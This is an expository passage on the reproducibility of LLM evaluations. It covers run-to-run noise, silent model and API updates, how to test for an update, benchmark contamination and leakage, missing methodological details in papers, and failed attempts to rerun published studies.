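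Small differences in scores between runs can change a ranking considerably. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini three times on the abstracts of 11,513 papers. The scores for a given paper had an average standard deviation of 0.227, but the rankings from any two runs had an average correlation of only 0.363, where 1 would mean the same order. When a model gives most papers nearly the same score, even slight noise can reorder them. Anyone who used a single run to pick the top tenth of papers would get a rather different list the next time.

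Results on other tasks are much steadier. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code graded the same 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart. The agreement between the total marks was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But the totals hid less consistent marking on a question that involved a drawing, where agreement was only 0.52 and just 5 of the 15 marks were identical.

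A model can also be consistent because it always gives the same verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade attempts at open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But on some of the stricter criteria, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent because it failed every submission. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual items of the marking scheme.

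Run-to-run variation also limits how small an effect a study can detect. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted wrong numbers in papers to test whether AI reviewers would lower the papers' scores. When Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet reviewed the same unaltered paper twice, its two scores differed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. The planted errors lowered scores by less than that, so one review of each version was not enough to tell whether the errors had affected a particular paper's score. The effect shows up only in the average over many papers.

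In *Jagged competencies*, Thomas, Romasanta and Priego (2026) gave ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral the same prompts on the same collection of texts for fifteen weeks. The three models differed significantly in reliability and consistency, though they could behave deterministically when the task was narrow and well defined. Thomas and colleagues conclude that researchers need to validate a model for each task. Models may be updated during a test that runs for months, so a different answer in week ten could be due to an update or to chance. Repeating the prompts several times within the same week helps to separate the two.

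### What an update does to a published comparison

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started the public argument about changing models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse.

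Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always said they weren't, so neither score showed whether GPT-4 could tell primes from other numbers. More generally, they found that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability from the newer version.

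Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime to the test, and accuracy fell from 84% in the earlier version of the model to 51% in the June version. They attributed this partly to the June version being less inclined to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which also fits a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Someone trying to reproduce a paper faces the same problem at first in either case, because the original prompt no longer gives the original result. But if a new prompt restores that result, the paper's claim about what the model can do may still hold.

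The two versions were dated, so OpenAI had not hidden the change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) examines Perspective, an online tool without dated versions that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. Researchers often use it to compare language models. Its operators retrain it from time to time and appear to have released some updates without a formal announcement.

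Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 text openings first scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, and the number of openings above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, although the counts give 46%. An average decrease of 0.10 removed nearly half of the toxic category because so many texts were close to the cutoff.

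They then rescored the unchanged stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public comparison that had been running for only about six months. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept the same value but fell three places because others had moved past it. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top, so a paper that identified only which models were in the top ten would still have been correct after the update, but a comparison of two models in the middle might not have been.

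Authors often made the problem worse by copying scores from earlier papers and scoring only their own new texts, so they were comparing results from two versions of the scoring tool. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts with the same version, which is possible if someone has saved them.

Guo had two current models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, judge 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% as worth accepting and Opus 5.5 only 10%. The verdict changed from accept to reject for 95 papers, and none changed from reject to accept. On a smaller set of papers, Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, but their acceptance rates still differed by 79 percentage points. Guo requested each version by name, but a conference that used an alias could see the same change in the middle of a review cycle.

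The two versions differed much less in which papers they rated better. When Guo had them place 57 papers on a scale from the weakest to the strongest submission, their placements had a correlation of 0.73. In this case, a result that depends on a fixed cutoff is more likely to change between versions than one that depends on the order. With Perspective, though, the order changed too, so researchers can't assume that rankings will stay the same.

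### Telling an update from noise

Suppose a model answered 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%) in the original paper, and a checker who runs a model with the same name a year later gets 128 (64%). The checker wants to know whether the model has changed or the drop is ordinary variation.

One way is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is

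$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. A drop of 6 points is well within that, so the checker would conclude that the test is too small to show anything.

But both runs used the same questions, and this calculation throws that information away. Much of the 9-point margin reflects the luck of getting an easy or a hard set, which can't explain a difference between two runs on one set. It is better to compare the answers question by question:

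| | Right in the new run | Wrong in the new run |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the original run** | 120 | 20 |
| **Wrong in the original run** | 8 | 52 |

The model got the same mark both times on 172 questions. On the other 28, it lost 20 and gained 8. If nothing had changed, each of these would have been equally likely to go either way, and the checker would expect about 14 of each. The test statistic is

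$$z = \frac{20 - 8}{\sqrt{20 + 8}} \approx 2.3$$

An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time by this approximation, or 3.6% by an exact calculation. The same 6-point drop now looks like moderate evidence of a change, but someone who ran this test every week for a year at the usual 5% threshold would expect two or three false alarms.

The checker should also rerun the original snapshot, if the provider still serves it. The value of $z$ depends only on the imbalance between losses and gains, so it doesn't show how many answers normally change between runs. Suppose a second run of the original snapshot loses 13 answers and gains 12. Then 25 changed answers are normal, and 28 is not unusual. The imbalance is the only sign of an update, and the checker needs more runs to confirm it. If the second run instead loses 2 and gains 1, then 28 changed answers are far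 more than usual. The model has almost certainly changed, and this would be true even if it had lost 14 answers and gained 14, leaving the total score at 70%.

The second run could also lose 19 and gain 9. The original snapshot's score would then have dropped by 5 points on its own, nearly as much as with the supposed update, so the checker would have little reason to blame a new snapshot. The first run may have been lucky, or the provider may have changed the serving software or a filter while keeping the weights.

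Guo's study included such reruns. On the first set of papers, 15 of 22 verdicts changed from accept to reject between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When Guo ran each version a second time, only one verdict changed for each, so noise can't explain the difference between versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was less stable, with five verdicts changing on a rerun, three down and two up. But 17 verdicts changed between it and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all down.

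Once the provider retires the original snapshot, the checker has only the repeated runs that the authors saved. Even the paired test needs the original answer to every question, and a paper that reports only "70%" doesn't provide those answers.

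## How changing training data alters what a test measures

When a provider retires a model, the obvious substitute is its successor, which usually has a later training cut-off, the date at which its training data end. The later the cut-off, the more likely the data are to include the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination. The data may also include the paper that reported the old model's results on the test. If the successor scores higher, it may be more capable or it may have trained on the test, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

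### Splitting a score into seen and unseen items

Suppose a share $c$ of the test items were in the model's training data. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = c \times A_{\text{seen}} + (1 - c) \times A_{\text{unseen}}$$

Take a retired model with $c = 0$ that scored 60%. Its successor trained on 30% of the items and gets 95% of those right, but only 62% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The successor scores

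$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.7 \times 62\% = 71.9\%$$

A paper would report a gain of 11.9 points, but only 2 of these are improvement on unseen items. The other 9.9 come from the 33-point gap between seen and unseen items, multiplied by 0.3.

This breakdown assumes that the seen items are no easier than the others. They could well be easier, for example if they cover familiar material that many websites discuss. Suppose the retired model's saved answers look like this:

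| | Items the successor trained on (30%) | Other items (70%) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired model | 74% | 54% | 60% |
| Successor | 95% | 62% | 71.9% |

Both totals are the same as before, but now the successor is 8 points better on the questions it had not trained on. To tell the two cases apart, a checker needs the retired model's answer to every question and a list of the questions the successor trained on. For a closed model, usually nobody outside the company knows which questions those are. A model with no contamination and a true accuracy of 71.9% would also produce the same published score.

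Even the accuracy on unseen items can be inflated. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on differently worded equivalents of test items. The models also improved on held-back items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. In the invented example, training on 30% of the test may therefore have helped with the other 70%, and the 2-point improvement could disappear on a different test of the same skill.

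### How test items get into training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where many tests are freely available. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, is especially exposed because its problems come from open-source projects whose code many developers train on. That code can include the fixes that the test uses as its reference answers.

Developers often try to remove test items before training by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such copies in the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published these data. (Post-training is the later stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve tasks.) At realistic rates of contamination, training on reworded copies raised scores on held-back items about as much as training on exact copies, or more.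 Training on items that only covered similar topics had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from extra practice in the subject.

Researchers have also supplied test items to model developers by running their experiments through a chatbot. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) examined 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on text sent through the API. In 90 of the papers (42%), the researchers had used the website. They could have opted out of training, but the review found no evidence that any did.

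Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. That figure is rough because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it mentioned using only part of one. Only about 5.6% of the samples came from parts of datasets that the papers identified as test or development data. Nearly all the rest came from datasets that the researchers had not divided into training and test parts.

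Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these samples it trained on. If it did use them, they would have been unusually helpful, because researchers typed in the test items with instructions for the task, and some included the correct answers. The samples would also have been hard to filter out, since researchers often shortened or altered the items. Someone who checks a paper through a chat website can also give a company test items by accident, making the test less useful for the next checker.

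### Looking for contamination from outside

Researchers can look for contamination without seeing the training data by checking whether a model can reproduce test material from memory. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified and stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, partly because of what it found. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The Decoder lists the models as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve a problem if they had trained on it.

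Recitation shows that $c$ is above zero, but not how large it is. A model that can't recite the test may still have trained on it. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some closed models have filters that block long passages of training text, and that training on an item can help a model even if it hasn't memorised the item word for word.

A replacement test can have other problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken.

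Another approach is to use only questions written after the model's training ended. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreshBench, a test built from prediction-market questions, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on 7 June 2024. Accuracy declined for events after a model's release, and newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT started higher but declined faster. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the models could no longer rely on remembered facts, but events further beyond the training data are also harder to predict.

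With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the provider's stated data cut-off, and later stages of training may use newer data. Zhu and colleagues avoided relying on the cut-off by treating only events after the model's release as future events. This is safe for a fixed snapshot, but an alias may point to a snapshot released after the test.

Recently dated text can also contain old information. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify samples of text, it labelled 92% of the BBC articles as about recent events, but 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical. A model could easily have learned the facts in those Wikipedia texts from an older source.

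A more basic limitation of fresh questions is that nobody can put them to a retired closed model. Someone checking an old paper can get an uncontaminated score for the successor, but no score for the original on the same questions.

Researchers can also reword the old questions so that remembering the exact text helps less. But in experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on a reworded copy of a benchmark helped models with the original, so training on the original probably helps with a reworded copy too. Newly generated problems are safer, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduces a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. However, arithmetic is a narrower skill than the competition mathematics in the tests the program was meant to check.

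Researchers can find the closest training example for each test item, then report accuracy separately for items that closely resemble the training data and items that don't. This is more informative than a single score, but outsiders can't do it if the model's training data are secret.

### Leakage in scientific models

Contamination is one form of leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches a model before the test. Leakage also affects much smaller models that scientists train themselves, for example to diagnose a disease from scans. These scientists usually have the whole dataset while they build the model, so they can easily let test data in by accident.

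In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers in which scientists had reported such errors in their own fields. These papers covered 17 fields and 294 affected studies. By its latest update in May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest the true number is vastly higher.

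One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648 studies, so the total depends heavily on which fields people have reviewed. Twenty of the 41 papers report how many studies they checked, and together those 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. That isn't an estimate for science as a whole, because people may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect problems.

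Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. For example, one study that predicted high blood pressure included the use of blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Another predicted gene mutations from images of tissue, but images from the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. Its test therefore measured performance on patients the model had already trained on, while the claim was about new patients.

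Leakage can account for all of a reported advance. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in all four that claimed complex machine-learning models outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the authors had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two more reused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

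Rerunning the original code in these cases would give the same inflated scores. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if its authors also analysed the data correctly, which is stricter than requiring the same number again. They add that nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

### Protein structures that resemble the training data

In drug research, it is unusually easy to see how training data affects a test, because much of the data is public. "Cofolding" methods such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a molecule that binds to the protein, as many drugs do. These methods are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

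Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar methods on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for all four methods. For each structure, they looked for the most similar one in the older part of the archive and scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

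The score is the overlap between the two ligands, in shape and chemical features, multiplied by the share of the protein's binding pocket that lines up. If the ligands overlap by 80% and half the pocket lines up, the score is 40. A prediction counted as successful if the ligand was less than 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) from its true position and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate.

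All four methods did better on structures that resembled their training data. To check whether unfamiliar structures were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues also ran a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a known protein shape. Given the correct shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure. On the most familiar structures, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, which is strong evidence that much of AlphaFold 3's success there could come from memorized training data.

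A test based only on dates would have hidden most of this. Although every structure was newer than the cut-off, 75% of the ligands had a similarity score above 50. In PoseBusters, a commonly used benchmark, the figure was 87%. By the mixture formula, a method that succeeded on 80% of familiar structures and 30% of unfamiliar ones (again, invented numbers) would score 67.5% on a test with 75% familiar structures and 73.5% on one with 87%.

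Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1 (one of the four methods), has a training cut-off nearly two years later, which added more than 25,000 archive entries. The extra data made more of the test structures familiar, raising $c$ in the formula, but Boltz-2 was not noticeably better than Boltz-1 at predicting unfamiliar ones.

A similarity split also depends on choosing the right measure of similarity. AlphaFold 3's developers had validated it using limits on similarity in protein sequence and ligand chemical structure. Škrinjar and colleagues found that these limits missed many cases in which a similar ligand sat in a similar pocket in nearly the same position. Reviewers of their preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), raised another possible leak. AlphaFold 3's developers had chosen between versions of the model using structures from after the training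 cut-off, and some of these may also be in Runs N' Poses, which could make AlphaFold 3's scores slightly too high.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results. The team had determined but not published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, so no outside developer could have trained on those structures. On the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled the most similar one in its training data.

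The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared how the ligands sat in the pocket. All the Mac1 ligands bind at the same site, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the training cut-offs. A ligand can therefore differ chemically from those in the training data but still bind in a similar way.

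AlphaFold 3 was also poor at predicting unusual changes in the protein's shape, getting 4 of 19 right for one type and none of 20 for another. But memory alone doesn't explain why Boltz-2 did worse than the other two methods, since its training data had a later cut-off. These methods can probably handle new ligands for a well-studied protein, but the evidence that they can handle unfamiliar ways of binding is much weaker.

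Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced that its closed model IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar structures in the Runs N' Poses benchmark. The success rates were 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. The version of the benchmark described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page has only 76 structures in this group. If Isomorphic Labs used that version, the difference would be about 20 structures.

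These structures differ from those in the public archive up to September 2021, but some might closely resemble IsoDDE's training data if it also trained on private structures from drug companies. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals notes that Isomorphic had tried to get access to such data and that outsiders don't know how much the data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is seeing gains with public data. IsoDDE may well be a real advance, but outsiders can't recalculate the similarity scores without its training data. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, amorehead points out that they can't run the model on new structures either.

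### What open weights leave unknown

Downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. This matters for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that is strong at mathematics. Several studies improved its scores with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally the reward goes to correct answers, but some studies found that Qwen2.5 improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

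Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they can't have taught the model any new mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* traces the gains to contamination. They appeared mostly on well-known tests such as MATH-500 and AIME, and other models such as Llama seldom showed them. The paper's analysis indicates that Qwen2.5's training data probably contained material from these tests. If so, the extra training may have made the model better at recalling answers it had already memorised.

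Another team could reproduce the improvement by downloading the same weights and repeating the training, but the conclusion that the training method improves reasoning could still be wrong. To check that conclusion, the team would need to try the method on problems that Qwen2.5 had never trained on, or on a model from a different family.

Published training data help more, because researchers can search them for the test. They have to search by meaning as well as exact wording, as with Olmo 3. Even without the data, open weights have a clear advantage over a closed model because the downloaded file doesn't change. The model's $c$ for an old test stays the same, and researchers can run it on questions written years later.

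## What papers leave out about their experiments

Downloaded weights stay the same, but a checker still needs to know how the authors used the model. With a closed model, the paper and the files released with it may be the only record of the experiment. Authors often leave out details that would take a line or two to include, so the checker has to guess.

### What a rerun needs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what looked like the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which one to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds. One team used the benchmark's official scaffold, but its version label had since changed, so it was unclear which version the team had run.

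Other omissions cause similar trouble:

| Missing detail | What a checker can't tell |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Which of several models with the same general name gave the answers |
| Date of the run | Which snapshot an alias pointed to, and which serving software and filters the provider was using |
| Prompt | Whether a different score comes from the model or from the wording |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Whether the score is a single draw, an average or the best of several attempts |
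| Reasoning effort | How much working the model did before it answered |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code or look things up online |
| Scaffold | What feedback the model got, and when it had to stop |
| Code dependencies | Which versions of other people's software the authors' code needs |
| Scoring script | What counted as a correct answer |

The date of a run is especially useful because it can make up for a missing snapshot name. If authors write only "GPT-4o" but add that they ran it on 3 March 2025, a checker may be able to look up which snapshot the alias pointed to that day. Without the date, the checker knows only that the run took place after the model was released and before the paper was.

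When papers leave out the number of attempts per task, very different measurements can all appear as "accuracy". Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Its expected score is 40% with one attempt per task, but $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ with five independent attempts if one success counts as solving the task.

The alias problem also affects software environments. Researchers often package the operating system and all the libraries an experiment needs into a single file called a container image. An image can have a tag, such as "latest", which its owner can later move to a different image. It also has a digest, a long code calculated from its contents that changes whenever they do. If a paper gives only the tag, someone checking the work may therefore download the wrong software.

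Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information: the benchmark's version and tasks, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the resources used, and the reasons for failures. Each counted as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). The eight papers that introduced tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, averaged 0.38. The other four, which were older and used simple question sets, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest or reported the tokens, time or money used to run the models.

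Cost matters partly because it can show how many attempts went into a score. Researchers may also be tempted to run only part of a test to save money. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running them all with a scaffold costs thousands of dollars per model. Using a subset is reasonable as long as the paper identifies it.

The averages are rough because a single auditor scored each paper once, and for two of the papers read only the abstract and the code repository's introduction. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, partly because it got a zero in the scaffold category even though it didn't use a scaffold. Without that category, it would still score only 0.25. All of these papers introduced benchmarks, and later papers that use those benchmarks may describe their runs better.

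### How often authors give these details

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested named LLMs on practical tasks, many in medicine, law, education or programming. They used an LLM from DeepSeek to read all the abstracts and the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in machine-readable form.

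| Detail | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The last row covers up to six settings: prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, and whether several agents worked together. A setting counts only if the model had it, so a paper that tested an early GPT-3.5 isn't penalized for not mentioning reasoning.

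Papers outside the 1.18% may still be possible to rerun. Authors who sent plain questions to a model may not have thought to write that they used no tools, and a checker who assumes they used none will often be right. But the table can also make papers look more complete than they are. Writing "we used few-shot prompting" (giving the model a few worked examples) discloses the strategy, but a checker needs the actual examples. The six settings also don't include the snapshot or the date.

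Reporting habits differ a lot between fields. About 28% of the medical papers gave an evaluation date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers disclosed every applicable setting. Reporting probably also depends on the journal. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from leading journals, in which 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

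Abstracts leave out even more. Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models mention whether reasoning was turned on, and an estimated 52.5% state their conclusion about AI or LLMs in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year.

When an abstract states a finding about one model as a finding about AI in general, results from a newer model can contradict it even if the original experiment was sound. For example, a newer model that reads heart traces well is a counterexample to the claim that AI misreads them, but it is not evidence against the claim that GPT-4o does.

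The 52.5% estimate itself relies on an LLM's classifications. When Gringras and Salahshoor had the model classify the same abstracts twice at temperature zero, it gave the same answer 88.7% of the time. They corrected for its errors using 231 papers that two people had also classified. The share came to 50.2% using one person's labels and 58.6% using the other's, so "about half" is a fair summary.

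Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two main topic areas they checked. They could read the full text of only a quarter of the papers they included, and half of the ones they read were in medicine. Medical authors give dates more often than most, so the share of all included papers that give dates could be lower than 18.4%.

### How far the tested models were behind

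Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far each paper's model was behind the best one available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap for a paper is

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}_{\text{best public model on the test date}} - \text{ECI}_{\text{model tested}}$$

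If a paper tested several models, the calculation uses the one with the highest ECI. Across the 12,668 papers with a usable score, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The formula needs a test date, which most papers don't give. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date of 180 days before publication, or the day of the model's release if that was later. The assumption has a large effect because the best available model keeps improving. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier.

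For the 746 scored papers that did state a date, the median was only 3.52. One possible reason is that authors typically run their tests well over 180 days before publication. If so, comparing their model with the best one available six months before publication would make their choice look worse than it was at the time.

The papers with dates may also differ from the rest. Authors who record the date may be more careful about choosing a current model. The dated papers all come from the quarter of papers with readable full texts, which has relatively many from 2023 and 2024 and few from 2026. This matters because the median gap is 12.63 points for 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would separate these explanations. If their median rose to around 10, the assumption would explain most of the difference, whereas if it stayed near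 3.5, the papers themselves would.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 of the scored papers, the main model was identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check this assumption for 189 of these papers, using a model named in the full text. It had made the gap too large in 119 cases and too small in none. Excluding papers with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowers the overall median to 7.49. Assuming the researchers used the best OpenAI model then in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21, though that is surely too generous to many of them.

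The two human coders also agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of 177 cases. Their plan required them to stop if agreement was that low, but they noticed too late. The disagreement probably matters less than the missing dates, because other rules for choosing the main model gave medians between 10.45 and 14.01.

Most researchers seem to have tested models behind the frontier, but the typical gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. These papers are hard to rerun and audit because they leave out details.

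The gap between the models in papers and the best models grew by an estimated 4.07 points per year, and it grew under every assumption about dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried. Over roughly the same period, the best models improved by about 12.5 points per year, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

A large gap doesn't make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments, and they don't know which conclusions would change with a newer model. They tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20).

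They found that, in fields where readers would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers combined three problems: they used a model at least 12 points behind, reported few or no settings, and drew a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if the third problem requires only a general conclusion or a missing comparison, rather than both.

### What happened when researchers tried to rerun the studies

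In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published experiments. They began with 78 articles from ICSE 2024, a leading software-engineering conference. Because so few had usable files, they added seven articles with ACM artefact badges from another conference, ASE 2024.

| Stage | Articles left | What happened to the others |
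|---|---|---|
| Experiments with LLMs | 85 | |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 | 16 used only other models, so the team set them aside |
| Seemed to have complete, working files | 18 | 51 didn't seem to, at first inspection |
| Ran, sometimes after repairs | 5 | 13 had missing files, software conflicts, withdrawn models or other faults |
| Partly reproduced | 2 | 3 gave mostly different results |
| Fully reproduced | 0 | |

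Most of the 85 articles could not be rerun, however the LLM behaved, because 35 came with no code or data and another 15 had files too incomplete to repair. Eight didn't name their model. Only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 gave the prompts or at least a template.

Of the 18 articles that looked promising, six had missing files, six had trouble with the versions of other software they needed, and five had programming errors, such as file locations that existed only on the authors' computers. Five depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. An article could have several of these problems, but only model withdrawal is specific to closed LLMs. The team could sometimes fix software conflicts by finding an older version, but they could do nothing about withdrawn models.

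They repeated each of the five remaining experiments up to 30 times, stopping earlier if the cost reached $500, and checked whether the published value fell within the middle 95% of their results.

The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but in the reruns only about 46% to 55% did. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain this, since the best of 15 runs reached only 56%. The study named the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild the environment that tests the translated programs. The choice of snapshot or the rebuilt environment could have caused the drop, and so could a mistake in the original study.

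When Angermeir and colleagues reran a study of code summarisation, even its conclusion changed. The study had proposed adding extra information to the prompt. In the reruns, this method still beat the simpler baseline for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. Most of the original experiments used a version of Codex that OpenAI had since withdrawn. For the rest, the paper gave only the name GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Angermeir and colleagues used its January 2024 snapshot.

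When Angermeir and colleagues reran a study of writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), only 5 of 26 values matched the published ones. The article named the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the released code didn't, and the reruns used the January 2024 snapshot. The scoring code was also missing, so they reconstructed it from the description.

Two studies did better. In one, on finding security flaws, about two-thirds of the values matched. But some results varied so much between runs that almost any published value would have matched. In one setup, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82%. The other study extracted information from software logs, and 25 of its 32 values matched. Most of the rest were close, and the reruns often did slightly better than the original. This study used a fixed model snapshot, which may have helped,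 but Angermeir and colleagues found no characteristic of the five studies that was reliably associated with successful reproduction.

For at least three of these five reruns, the original paper either didn't specify a snapshot or specified a different one from the one used in the rerun. This makes those reruns partly replications and makes a mismatch in results harder to interpret.

Full reproduction is also a strict standard for a study with many results. Even if nothing had changed, each published value would have about a 5% chance of falling outside the middle 95% of reruns. If a study had 32 independent values, all of them would fall inside that range only about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). The real chance is probably higher because results from the same study are usually related. Still, one or two misses among 32 values would not be a reason for concern.

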